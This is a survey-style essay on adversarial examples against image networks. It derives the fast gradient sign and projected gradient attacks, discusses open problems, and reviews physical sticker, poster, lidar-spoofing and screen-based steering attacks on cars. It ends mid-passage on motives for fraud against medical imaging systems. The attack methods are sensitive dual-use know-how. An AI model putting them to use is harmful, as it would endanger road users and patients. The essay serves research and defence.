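# Open Challenges in the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Driving and Medicine

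## Adversarial examples and the three problems that surveys leave open

Deep neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They are now the usual way to make a computer recognise what a picture shows, including in driving systems and medical imaging. They also have a well-documented weakness, which is that a very slight change to a picture, chosen to mislead the network, can make it give a wrong answer even though the picture looks the same to a human viewer. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

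*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the weakness to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an effective way to construct adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group showed that it worked on deep networks for images. Defences followed, and then attacks that broke them. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the first years of this research and closed with three unsolved problems. Explaining them requires a few definitions and two formulas.

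### From pixels to an answer

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, which programs commonly divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The network sends this list, x, through a chain of layers:

f(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾(… f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x)))

Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as setting negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights, collectively written θ. The last layer produces one score for each class ("panda", "gibbon" and so on), and the softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The predicted class is the one with the largest pᵢ, and people usually read that pᵢ as the network's confidence.

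Training also needs a loss, J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network is on a given picture, where y is the correct label. A common loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

The gradient of the loss J is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. Training uses the slopes for the weights, θ, to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also gives the slopes for the pixels, written ∇ₓJ. Each of these is the rate at which the loss would rise if a single colour value became slightly brighter while the network stayed the same. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss.

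### The definition and its scale

Take a picture x with correct label y, which the network classifies correctly, and add a change δ to it. The result x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change stays within a stated limit ε, the perturbation budget;
- f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the network's answer is now wrong;
- the correct label of x + δ is still y.

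The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by a small amount, while an ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few values if the rest barely change.

A typical budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of how simple the early assumptions about attackers were. It lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. This change is hard to see, but the attacker may alter all 150,528 values at once and choose the direction for each separately. Even two options per value give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ combinations, too many to check a network by trying them all.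 Half this budget is often enough to cause an error. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network identified with 98.23% confidence and then misread after a change of at most 4/255 per value.

What counts as a small change depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they attacked networks that read handwritten digits. Anyone can see changes this large. They defend the figure by arguing that nearly all pixels in those images are either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

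The third condition is hard to check because only a person can judge whether the correct label still applies. In practice, researchers use the budget as a proxy for that judgement. Rando and colleagues treat correct answers within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This seems right, because a network that fails at 8/255 is fragile, but one that passes may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

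Yuan and colleagues reverse the definition and look for the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. This distance measures how far a given picture is from one the network misclassifies. Guo and colleagues fix the budget in advance, which makes it possible to count the test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The share of test pictures it classifies correctly under attack is its robust accuracy, and the share it classifies correctly when they are unaltered is its clean accuracy.

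### Two attacks as formulas

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, makes an adversarial example in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to every colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. To make the altered picture, the attacker multiplies these signs by ε and adds the result to x. This moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

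The attack uses the sign of the slope because the loss is nearly linear for small changes, J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇ₓJ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the product on the right is largest when every entry equals ε with the sign of its slope, and the loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this near-linearity to explain why adversarial examples exist, though theirs is one of several rival explanations. For logistic regression, a very simple classifier, the formula gives exactly the worst change within the budget. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of one such model, which told threes from sevens, from 1.6% to 99%. The approximation was also good enough to fool larger networks. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the attack made GoogLeNet, then a leading network, classify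 a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

A deep network's loss is curved, however, and one long step along a straight line can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and looks at the slopes again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The attack starts from x₀, usually the original picture plus a small random change within the budget. At step t, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current picture xₜ and moves every value by α, which is smaller than ε, in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of that range, and any value below 0 or above 1 back to the valid scale. The attacker repeats this a fixed number of times and keeps the last picture. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the whole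 change δ to length ε if it is longer.

Kurakin and colleagues had already published the loop without the random start in 2016, as the basic iterative method. Vassilev and colleagues credit the projected version to Madry and colleagues, who also gave adversarial training its usual modern form. Both attacks have a targeted variant, in which the attacker picks a wrong label and changes the picture to lower the loss for that label.

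These searches can prove that an adversarial example exists but not that none does, which causes much of the difficulty in evaluation. The loss has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs from one starting point may stop on a low one. A better attack may therefore succeed where another failed, so robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on the true figure.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

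If an attack is a search for the highest loss within the budget, the natural defence is to choose weights for which even that highest loss is low:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which a few steps of projected gradient descent approximate in practice. The E is an average over the training images and their labels. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images, which the program must regenerate as the weights change.

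Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training that averaged the ordinary loss with the loss on pictures altered by their one-step method. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, measured only against the one-step attack. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Yuan and colleagues report that when Kurakin's group applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, the networks became resistant to one-step attacks but gained nothing against iterative ones. The search for altered pictures during training was too weak, and the networks learnt to withstand only the ones it found.

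Vassilev and colleagues (2025) still count adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have held up. They note that it usually lowers clean accuracy and multiplies the computation needed for training, because an attack must run before each weight update.

### Noise, weather, poisoned data and plain mistakes

Several other failures resemble vulnerability to adversarial examples but have different remedies. The most similar is failure under random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images did little to protect networks against adversarial examples. They trained networks on digits with two versions of random noise, each as large as the attacker's budget, and then attacked them. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, whereas the attacker's changes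 all shift the sum in the same direction. A network can therefore tolerate heavy noise and still misclassify an image after a deliberate change of the same size.

Fog, rain and low sun alter a picture by much more than 8 steps per value, but unlike an attack, they aren't chosen to fool the network. Engineers can photograph these conditions, add the pictures to the training set and report average performance over them. That average doesn't measure adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case within a perturbation budget.

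In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the network learns something wrong, whereas the maker of an adversarial example changes only the inputs to a network that has already been trained. Some attacks, such as backdoor attacks, need access at both stages. The attacker trains the network to respond to a secret pattern and later presents an input containing that pattern. Yuan and colleagues exclude all attacks on training from their survey.

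Every network also makes ordinary errors, misclassifying some unaltered pictures. Clean accuracy, the share of these pictures it classifies correctly, is a poor guide to robust accuracy, as the model for threes and sevens showed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an adversary can often reduce a system with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, far below the accuracy of even the least informed human. It concludes that robustness and accuracy are separate measures of progress.

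### What the attacker knows and can touch

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which states assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute the gradient ∇ₓJ exactly. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence in place.

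In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the network's outputs. The attacker can submit many slightly different images and estimate the gradients from the returned scores. Some methods need only the final label, and recent ones typically use fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model, attack it with full knowledge of its workings, and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. In grey-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge of the network, such as its design but not its weights.

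A physical attack alters an object or scene in front of a sensor rather than the digital file. The term describes where the change is made, so a physical attack may be white-box or black-box. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the change must survive printing, distance, viewing angle and light. An early example used printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition. In 2016, Kurakin's group used photographs from a mobile phone and found that changes from the one-step method survived the camera better than the finely tuned changes from iterative methods.

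Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within ε. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without calculating gradients. The study covered only cases the detector was unsure of, so it does not show how many pages fooled the detector outright. Still, it is a reason not to assume that criminals' attacks stay within an ℓ∞ budget.

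### The three problems in the survey of 2017

The survey first appeared in December 2017 and covered papers from before November of that year, although a later revision cites a few from 2018. Yuan and colleagues call the three problems "major challenges" in the abstract of the accepted version.

Transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, makes the surrogate attack possible. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty: transfer between networks of the same design trained on different data, transfer between different designs for the same task, and transfer between tasks, such as from finding objects in a scene to labelling every pixel of it. Work before 2017 had shown the first two, and had also transferred adversarial examples from neural networks to other kinds of classifier. Yuan and colleagues knew of no method for transfer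 between tasks. They asked why transfer happens and how a defender could stop it.

The second open question was why adversarial examples exist, and the hypotheses fell into three families. The first was that the data are incomplete, and adversarial examples are rare cases that training and test sets hardly cover. The second was that the models lack some capability, though researchers disagreed about which, some blaming networks for being too linear and others for being too inflexible. The third was that no robust model is possible, at least for certain kinds of data, as two theoretical papers argued in 2018 under specific assumptions. If the data are incomplete, engineers need to collect more, and if the models are at fault, they need to design better ones, but if robustness is mathematically impossible, they can only limit the damage.

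Evaluation was the third. By 2017 the field had become an arms race in which a defence would stop the known attacks and then fail after someone made a slight change to one of them. Yuan and colleagues asked for three things:

- a method of evaluation that says something about new attacks as well as existing ones;
- a shared benchmark, since most authors published neither code nor parameters, and some had reached opposite conclusions because their settings differed;
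- coverage of varied applications, because almost all the work concerned image classification and nobody knew whether one method of evaluation could serve every task.

Two open-source libraries, Cleverhans and Foolbox, already offered standard attacks but no defences, and a 2017 competition at a large conference had tested attacks and defences against each other on 5,000 new images. The survey outlines a fuller benchmark in which attackers submit altered images, a crowd of people confirms that the images are still recognisable, and defenders then try to classify them. The crowd checks the third condition of the definition, which the usual calculations assume is met.

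These problems are connected. Researchers cannot know which attacks a test has left out unless they know why adversarial examples exist, and they need a reliable test to tell whether a proposed fix for transfer has worked.

### Whether later surveys list the same problems

Surveys still largely leave the same problems open, though the emphasis has moved. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) notes the limited understanding of why adversarial examples exist and criticises defences for being reactive, since each responds to an already known attack. These points correspond to the existence problem and the first part of the evaluation problem.

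The 2025 NIST taxonomy lists its own three key challenges: the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, theoretical limits on how robust a system can be, and evaluation. The theoretical limits concern the suspicion that no robust model is possible. The criticism of evaluation could have been written in 2017. Vassilev and colleagues find that results routinely can't be compared because reliable benchmarks are lacking, and that new defences often look strong until an unforeseen attack arrives, though they point to guidelines and benchmarks that have since appeared. Transferability is not on the list, but they say elsewhere that researchers are still trying to understand its causes.

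Guo and colleagues, also in 2025, put transferability first. Yuan and colleagues wanted to know how to stop transfer, but Guo and colleagues want to strengthen it, partly because artists and private individuals can use adversarial changes to protect their pictures from image generators. They note that attacks often lose force when the target has a fundamentally different design, so transfer is less dependable than the early results suggested. Their other two challenges are new. One is keeping a perturbation both invisible and effective, and the other is extending the work to newer kinds of model. They mention the causes of adversarial examples and the need for tests under real-world conditions only in their closing outlook. Transfer between tasks, for which the 2017 survey reported no method, is now one of the standard quantities that Guo and colleagues tell researchers to measure.

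In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on attacks that rely on transfer. They found no standard framework for evaluating these attacks, so published comparisons may be biased. This connects two of the old problems, since the shared benchmark that Yuan and colleagues asked for was still missing for transferability, the problem they had listed first.

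Rando and colleagues state the problems most bluntly. They call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and say that the field has struggled to explain the vulnerability and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. Their main subject is language models, where they think the same difficulties are worse, so they support this verdict on image classifiers with references rather than a long argument. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, also wrote several of the studies that broke earlier defences, and NIST's account of evaluation relies on the same studies. The agreement among these surveys is therefore less independent than it looks, and whether each problem is as open as claimed has to be judged from the experiments themselves.

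## How an attack on a driving system turns a wrong label into a wrong manoeuvre

A self-driving or driver-assistance system processes sensor data in three stages. Perception software identifies objects, lanes and signs. Planning software predicts what those objects will do and chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. An adversarial example acts on a network in the perception stage. Whether it hurts anyone depends on what the whole vehicle then does, called its system-level effect.

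Papers on the subject tend to compress the case for danger into a sentence or two. Written out, it runs like this:

1. An attacker can make the perception model give a wrong answer.
2. The attack keeps working as distance, viewing angle and light change.
3. The error survives the later stages, including object tracking, maps, other sensors and planning.
4. The car then does something dangerous.
5. Therefore adversarial examples endanger road users.

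The argument needs a single attack that satisfies all four premises on a single vehicle. Showing that one attack fools a model, another works at night and a third makes a simulated car brake is not enough, but most of the evidence is split up in this way. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks and complain that earlier surveys rarely trace an error through to the vehicle's behaviour on the road.

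### Fooling the model, at a distance and in poor light

Few researchers doubt that attackers can fool perception models. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) added computed shadows to photographs of German traffic signs, which cut one classifier's accuracy from 96% to 23%.

The best-known physical attack dates from 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues misled sign classifiers with printed black-and-white stickers on real signs. Their method, RP2, optimises the sticker for a range of plausible physical conditions instead of a single photograph. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the first study of how well such classifiers resist attack. A classifier only has to name the sign in a picture that already shows one. Cars use detectors, which must also find the sign in the scene,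 and Eykholt's group attacked those in a second paper the same year. Later stickers are less conspicuous. Ji and colleagues place theirs along the edge of the sign, away from the number or arrow that drivers look at, and report success rates of up to 90% against classifiers.

Distance and light affect attacks that imitate some signs more than others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that a detector labels as a particular traffic sign, although people should see only a logo or street art. They printed the posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. A poster that imitated a STOP sign fooled the detector in 85.4% of video frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. One that imitated a 5 km/h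 speed limit stayed above 96% in all three conditions, so some attacks do survive changes of distance and light, at least within 30 metres. However, these are success rates per frame, and a car does not act on single frames.

### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States, and attacked the function that recognises road signs and displays them to the driver. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which model.

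Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks, in which stickers prevent a system from detecting a real sign. They chose the three whose inventors had shown transfer between models in physical tests: RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Because the cars' own networks are secret, they prepared each attack on two public detectors as surrogates. None of the inventors had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice.

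Two of the cars recognised STOP signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both. The team attacked each of these five functions using three methods and two surrogates, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

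In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never succeeded. The other two succeeded in all three runs, and both involved STOP signs on the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. FTE had the highest reported success rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also used it to fool a production car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

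Despite the low average, a car from a leading brand was easier to fool on this one function than the academic models. RP2 and SIB had reached only 18.9% and 46.1% against those models in their original transfer tests. Wang and colleagues could not find out why the car was easier to fool, because they had no access to its software.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them. Still, each earlier test they found on production cars had covered only one model.

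### Spatial memorization

Part of the explanation may be how a car stores a sign after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign with its position and kept it until they had passed the spot, a behaviour Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

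When a car stores the signs it detects, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a car normally detects a sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and needs to detect the sign for a time t in order to store it. It then has about m = d / (v·t) chances to store the sign before passing it. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate at the j-th chance, the probability of success for the whole approach is

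hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

An attack that works half the time at each of five chances scores 50% when averaged over frames, whether it hides a sign or makes a false one appear. With memorization, the hiding attack succeeds in only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of approaches because it must work at all five chances, while the appearing attack succeeds in about 97% because it needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues prove that hiding is never easier at equal rates, because the product of several rates cannot exceed the smallest of them and the chance of at least one success cannot fall below the largest.

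They then printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors with full knowledge of the target detector, and converted the results for speeds of 25 to 35 mph:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memorization |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

With RP2, the loss comes at close range. The attack worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would almost certainly detect the sign as it approached. When Wang and colleagues transferred the attacks to six other detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to an estimated 12.6% of approaches. SIB also has an appearing version, which had an estimated success rate of 64.2% under transfer.

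The formula multiplies the rates as though success at one distance were independent of success at the next. The outcomes are probably correlated, because the same network processes the same sticker in the same light, and in the car-park tests every combination succeeded either three times out of three or not at all. If so, hiding attacks are somewhat easier than the table suggests, and appearing attacks are somewhat harder.

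The formula also gives reason to doubt the car-park figure. A car takes more than 20 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The team chose the slow approach for safety, but it gave the cars several times as many chances to detect the sign as they would have on a road. Memorization also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the attacks fooled had it.

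### The 97% result

Ma and colleagues also tested their posters on two production cars from leading brands, and report success in 97% of runs. One car passed a poster imitating a 5 km/h limit sign, and the other passed one imitating a "Children Crossing" sign. The posters stood either directly ahead or to one side. Each car made ten passes per arrangement on a sunny afternoon while a researcher in the back seat watched the display. To prevent spatial memorization from affecting the results, the team cleared each car's memory between runs.

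The figure therefore covers two types of sign, two cars and good light. It doesn't include STOP signs, which one of the cars could not recognise. The test measured only whether the symbol appeared on the car's display, so it doesn't show whether a car would brake dangerously in response to a fake 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

Ma and colleagues tested the braking in a simulator. The car stopped for the fake STOP sign in all ten runs but never for three older posters. They attributed the difference to detection range. In outdoor footage, a detector recognised the fake sign from as far as 30 metres but one of the older posters only from about 15, which would leave a car too little time to react.

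The 97% and the 6.67% are compatible. Wang's team tried to make signs vanish, whereas Ma's team made them appear, which memorization makes much easier. Ma's team also used a newer method that transferred better between detectors than the older posters did. The teams tested different attacks on cars they do not identify, so nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains. The low figure for hiding attacks is not evidence that production cars resist appearing attacks.

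### Tracking, other sensors and maps

Besides cameras, many self-driving cars have lidar, which measures distances by firing laser pulses and detecting the returning light, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. An attacker with a suitable laser can overwrite the real lidar returns to add or remove objects from the scene. This is called spoofing. It is not strictly an adversarial example, because the attacker forges the measurement itself, but it is still a useful test of whether an error survives the later stages.

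*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that simply replaying spoofed pulses never produced a fake obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A real car reflects many more points, over a much wider angle, than the spoofing laser could imitate.

Zhang and colleagues explain how a limited attack can have a large effect. They draw each attack as a graph in which the nodes are errors and the links give the conditions under which one error causes the next. For example, a fake car created by lidar spoofing must appear very close to force hard braking directly, and objects nearer than five metres remain difficult to fake against modern sensors. But an attacker could instead create a moving object at medium range. The object may be missing from some frames, but the tracker fills the gaps. The prediction software then extends the object's path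 until it crosses the real car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Tracking and prediction can therefore amplify an error as well as filter it out, even when every stage after the sensor works as designed.

The strongest physical results come from attacks that delete objects from a lidar's data. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a roadside device they built that finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera and keeps a laser aimed at it from 110 metres away. Earlier experiments had only attacked cars moving at up to 5 km/h. Against a car moving at 60 km/h, the device removed objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance at that speed. They also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai,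 an open-source driving system, and the vehicle crashed into a mock-up of a parked car.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to satisfying the four premises at once, but the speed and the crash come from separate tests. Sato and colleagues explain on their project page that the removal attack on the Autoware vehicle took place at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. A collision at 60 km/h is a reasonable inference from the two tests together, but they did not demonstrate one.

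A car with several sensors can check one against another, but how much protection this gives depends on the rule that combines them. If the software accepts an object only when camera and lidar agree, an attacker must fool both to create a phantom object but only one to hide a real object. If the software accepts an object that either sensor reports, the attacker can create a phantom by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real object. A designer cannot make both kinds of attack harder by changing the rule alone.

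Researchers have rarely tested this stage. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in another *SoK*, examined 48 studies of attacks on driving perception from 2019 to 2025. Only six attacked the fusion step, where the software combines data from the sensors. Most relied on simulation or recorded data, and some recommended fusion as a defence without testing it. One fusion attack, from 2022, shapes fake lidar points to match the camera image, so the two sensors appear to confirm each other. Khan and colleagues add their own, which combines an infrared laser with lidar spoofing to create phantom objects that the fusion software accepts with high confidence. They have shown it only in a digital simulation.

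Researchers are still studying how far to trust such simulations. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that objects designed in simulation to defeat lidar detectors also worked in the real world, and concludes that simulation can substitute for physical tests. Another limitation is that much of the lidar research used early detectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that adds simulated spoofing to recordings of real drives, so that developers can test current detectors.

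Maps are the remaining safeguard, because a car with STOP signs marked on its map does not depend on detecting each one. Most cars with sign recognition may not have this protection. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the feature uses anything but the camera. A map also helps only if the car can locate itself on it, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a lidar spoofing attack on localization.

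### Cars that a single network drives

Some newer systems replace much of the chain with one network that plans a path from camera images. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, are increasingly used this way and can describe their decisions in words. Such systems have fewer separate stages that could stop an error before it affects the steering.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this to redirect a car instead of crashing it. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the target with a screen on the back of their car. They compute the pictures for the screen in advance, each designed to shift the target's steering by a chosen angle between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right. They optimise each picture against the worst-case background and sensor readings, much as adversarial training optimises a network against the worst-case perturbation. A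 rear-facing camera tracks the target's position, and the software switches pictures whenever the target drifts off the attacker's route.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack brought the target car to within a few metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes for each of the two models tested, a vision-language model and a conventional network. It succeeded on 12 or 13 of the 13 routes with one junction and on 10 of the 13 with three. When one route was repeated under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed to hold the car to its course in three, two with heavy rain and one with a low sun that reflected off the attacker's vehicle. A defence that smooths suspicious patches of the image cut successes on the shortest routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but in the four extra failures the car had already covered at least 98% of the route.

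The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small robot car for hobbyists, which was supposed to drive straight indoors behind another DonkeyCar carrying a phone. The pictures turned its wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left in one phase and 10 to 13 degrees to the right in others. This shows that the pictures can steer a camera-driven vehicle outside a simulator, but not that they can hijack a full-sized car in traffic.

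The simulated results are also limited because both models steer mainly by camera and the main tests assumed that the attacker had the target's weights. Sun and colleagues tested attacks without those weights only by transferring pictures between versions of the same model, on four routes. They also report no simulated run in which the car ahead showed a blank screen, so some of the effect could come from a tendency to follow the vehicle in front. However, the steering did change in the intended direction after about three quarters of the switches between pictures.

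Vision-language models may be harder to fool in other respects. MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained six of them to recognise signs, choose steering directions and detect vehicles, and compared them with conventional networks under three attacks: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on cars. The conventional networks lost about 33 to 73 percentage points of accuracy, while the vision-language models lost at most 16. Adversarial training raised one conventional sign classifier's accuracy under attack from 56% to 69%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95% to 74%.

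That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because all three attacks came from earlier research on conventional networks, and none was an adaptive attack on the new models. Researchers have since built attacks specifically for vision-language models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that caused several such models to issue wrong driving commands when seen from various viewpoints. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test patches designed to hide pedestrians at a crossing or alter steering on a motorway. These attacks required no access to the model's internals.

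An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording. In a closed-loop test, such as one run in a simulator, the output moves the car and changes what the camera sees next, so a small error may grow or correct itself. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of the driving model Alpamayo in closed loop and found that the harm depended on the version and the type of incident. The attacks often caused new failures in the older version, while the newer one was more robust. In some cases where the model was already failing, the attack reduced the number of incidents of one kind because it pushed the car into a different mistake. The size of the error in the output is therefore a poor guide to whether the car will crash.

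### Removing the sign instead

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues objected that someone who wants cars to miss a STOP sign can more easily remove the sign than alter it to fool a classifier. Removing it requires no surrogate model or printer, and also works on human drivers. If attackers can remove the sign, adversarial alterations add little danger, however high their success rate.

The objection is largely right about attacks that hide signs, and later measurements have strengthened it. Stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations, so removing the sign would be more reliable. A car also has to cope with signs that have fallen over or are hidden by a branch, and whatever protects it then, such as a map, will also help against stickers. The best reply is that people notice and report a missing sign, whereas a sticker that affects only machines could stay in place for months. The strength of that reply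 depends on how inconspicuous the sticker is and whether it works.

The objection is harder to apply to appearing attacks. An attacker could more easily put up a counterfeit sign, but that is illegal and other drivers would see it. Ma and colleagues argue that their posters avoid both problems because they leave real signs untouched and could hang on a billboard, the back of a van or a pedestrian's shirt. Their survey of 121 people only partly supports this. About a fifth thought the image showed a real sign, and 41% thought it likely to turn up in daily life, so most people found it odd.

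The objection that an attacker could simply remove the sign does not apply to the other attacks. An attacker cannot hide a parked car from a driver's view with a hand tool, or send a taxi to a different address by vandalising the road. These attacks are much harder to carry out, because they require a laser that tracks a moving sensor or a vehicle with a screen that stays in front of the target for the whole journey. The objection makes some attacks implausible, but not all of them.

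### Driverless services and real incidents

When Sato and colleagues wrote, Waymo was running driverless taxis in several cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. A year later, Sun and colleagues described the service as large-scale and still expanding. They also mention Baidu's Apollo Go, which operates outside the United States, and Aurora, whose lorries make driverless deliveries in Texas. These vehicles have no driver to overrule a wrong decision, but the attacks were tested on other vehicles. The production cars in the sign tests inform a human driver, and the vehicles that lost their way or crashed ran open-source software, mostly in simulation.

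Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the American road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. The count does not separate out attacks, so we cannot tell from it whether an adversarial example has ever caused a crash or whether anyone has used one maliciously.

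## Who could attack medical AI, and with what effect

Medical researchers worry most about attackers who work inside the healthcare system. Doctors, clinics, drug companies and insurers handle the images themselves, and their income can depend on the diagnosis. In the driving experiments, by contrast, the attacker is outside the vehicle and usually has nothing obvious to gain from misleading it.

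*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), a preprint, makes this argument, and a version of it appeared in *Science* in 2019. One example is a dermatologist who is paid for each operation. To prevent needless surgery, an insurer pays only if a network confirms the skin cancer from a photograph. The dermatologist adds a perturbation to photographs of borderline moles, so the network classifies them as malignant and the insurer pays. An auditor who opened the file would see an ambiguous mole and have little reason to suspect fraud.

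The argument has four premises: the attacker has a motive, the attacker can alter the file before the network reads it, an automated decision depends on the network's answer, and human review is too weak to catch the error. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

### Motive

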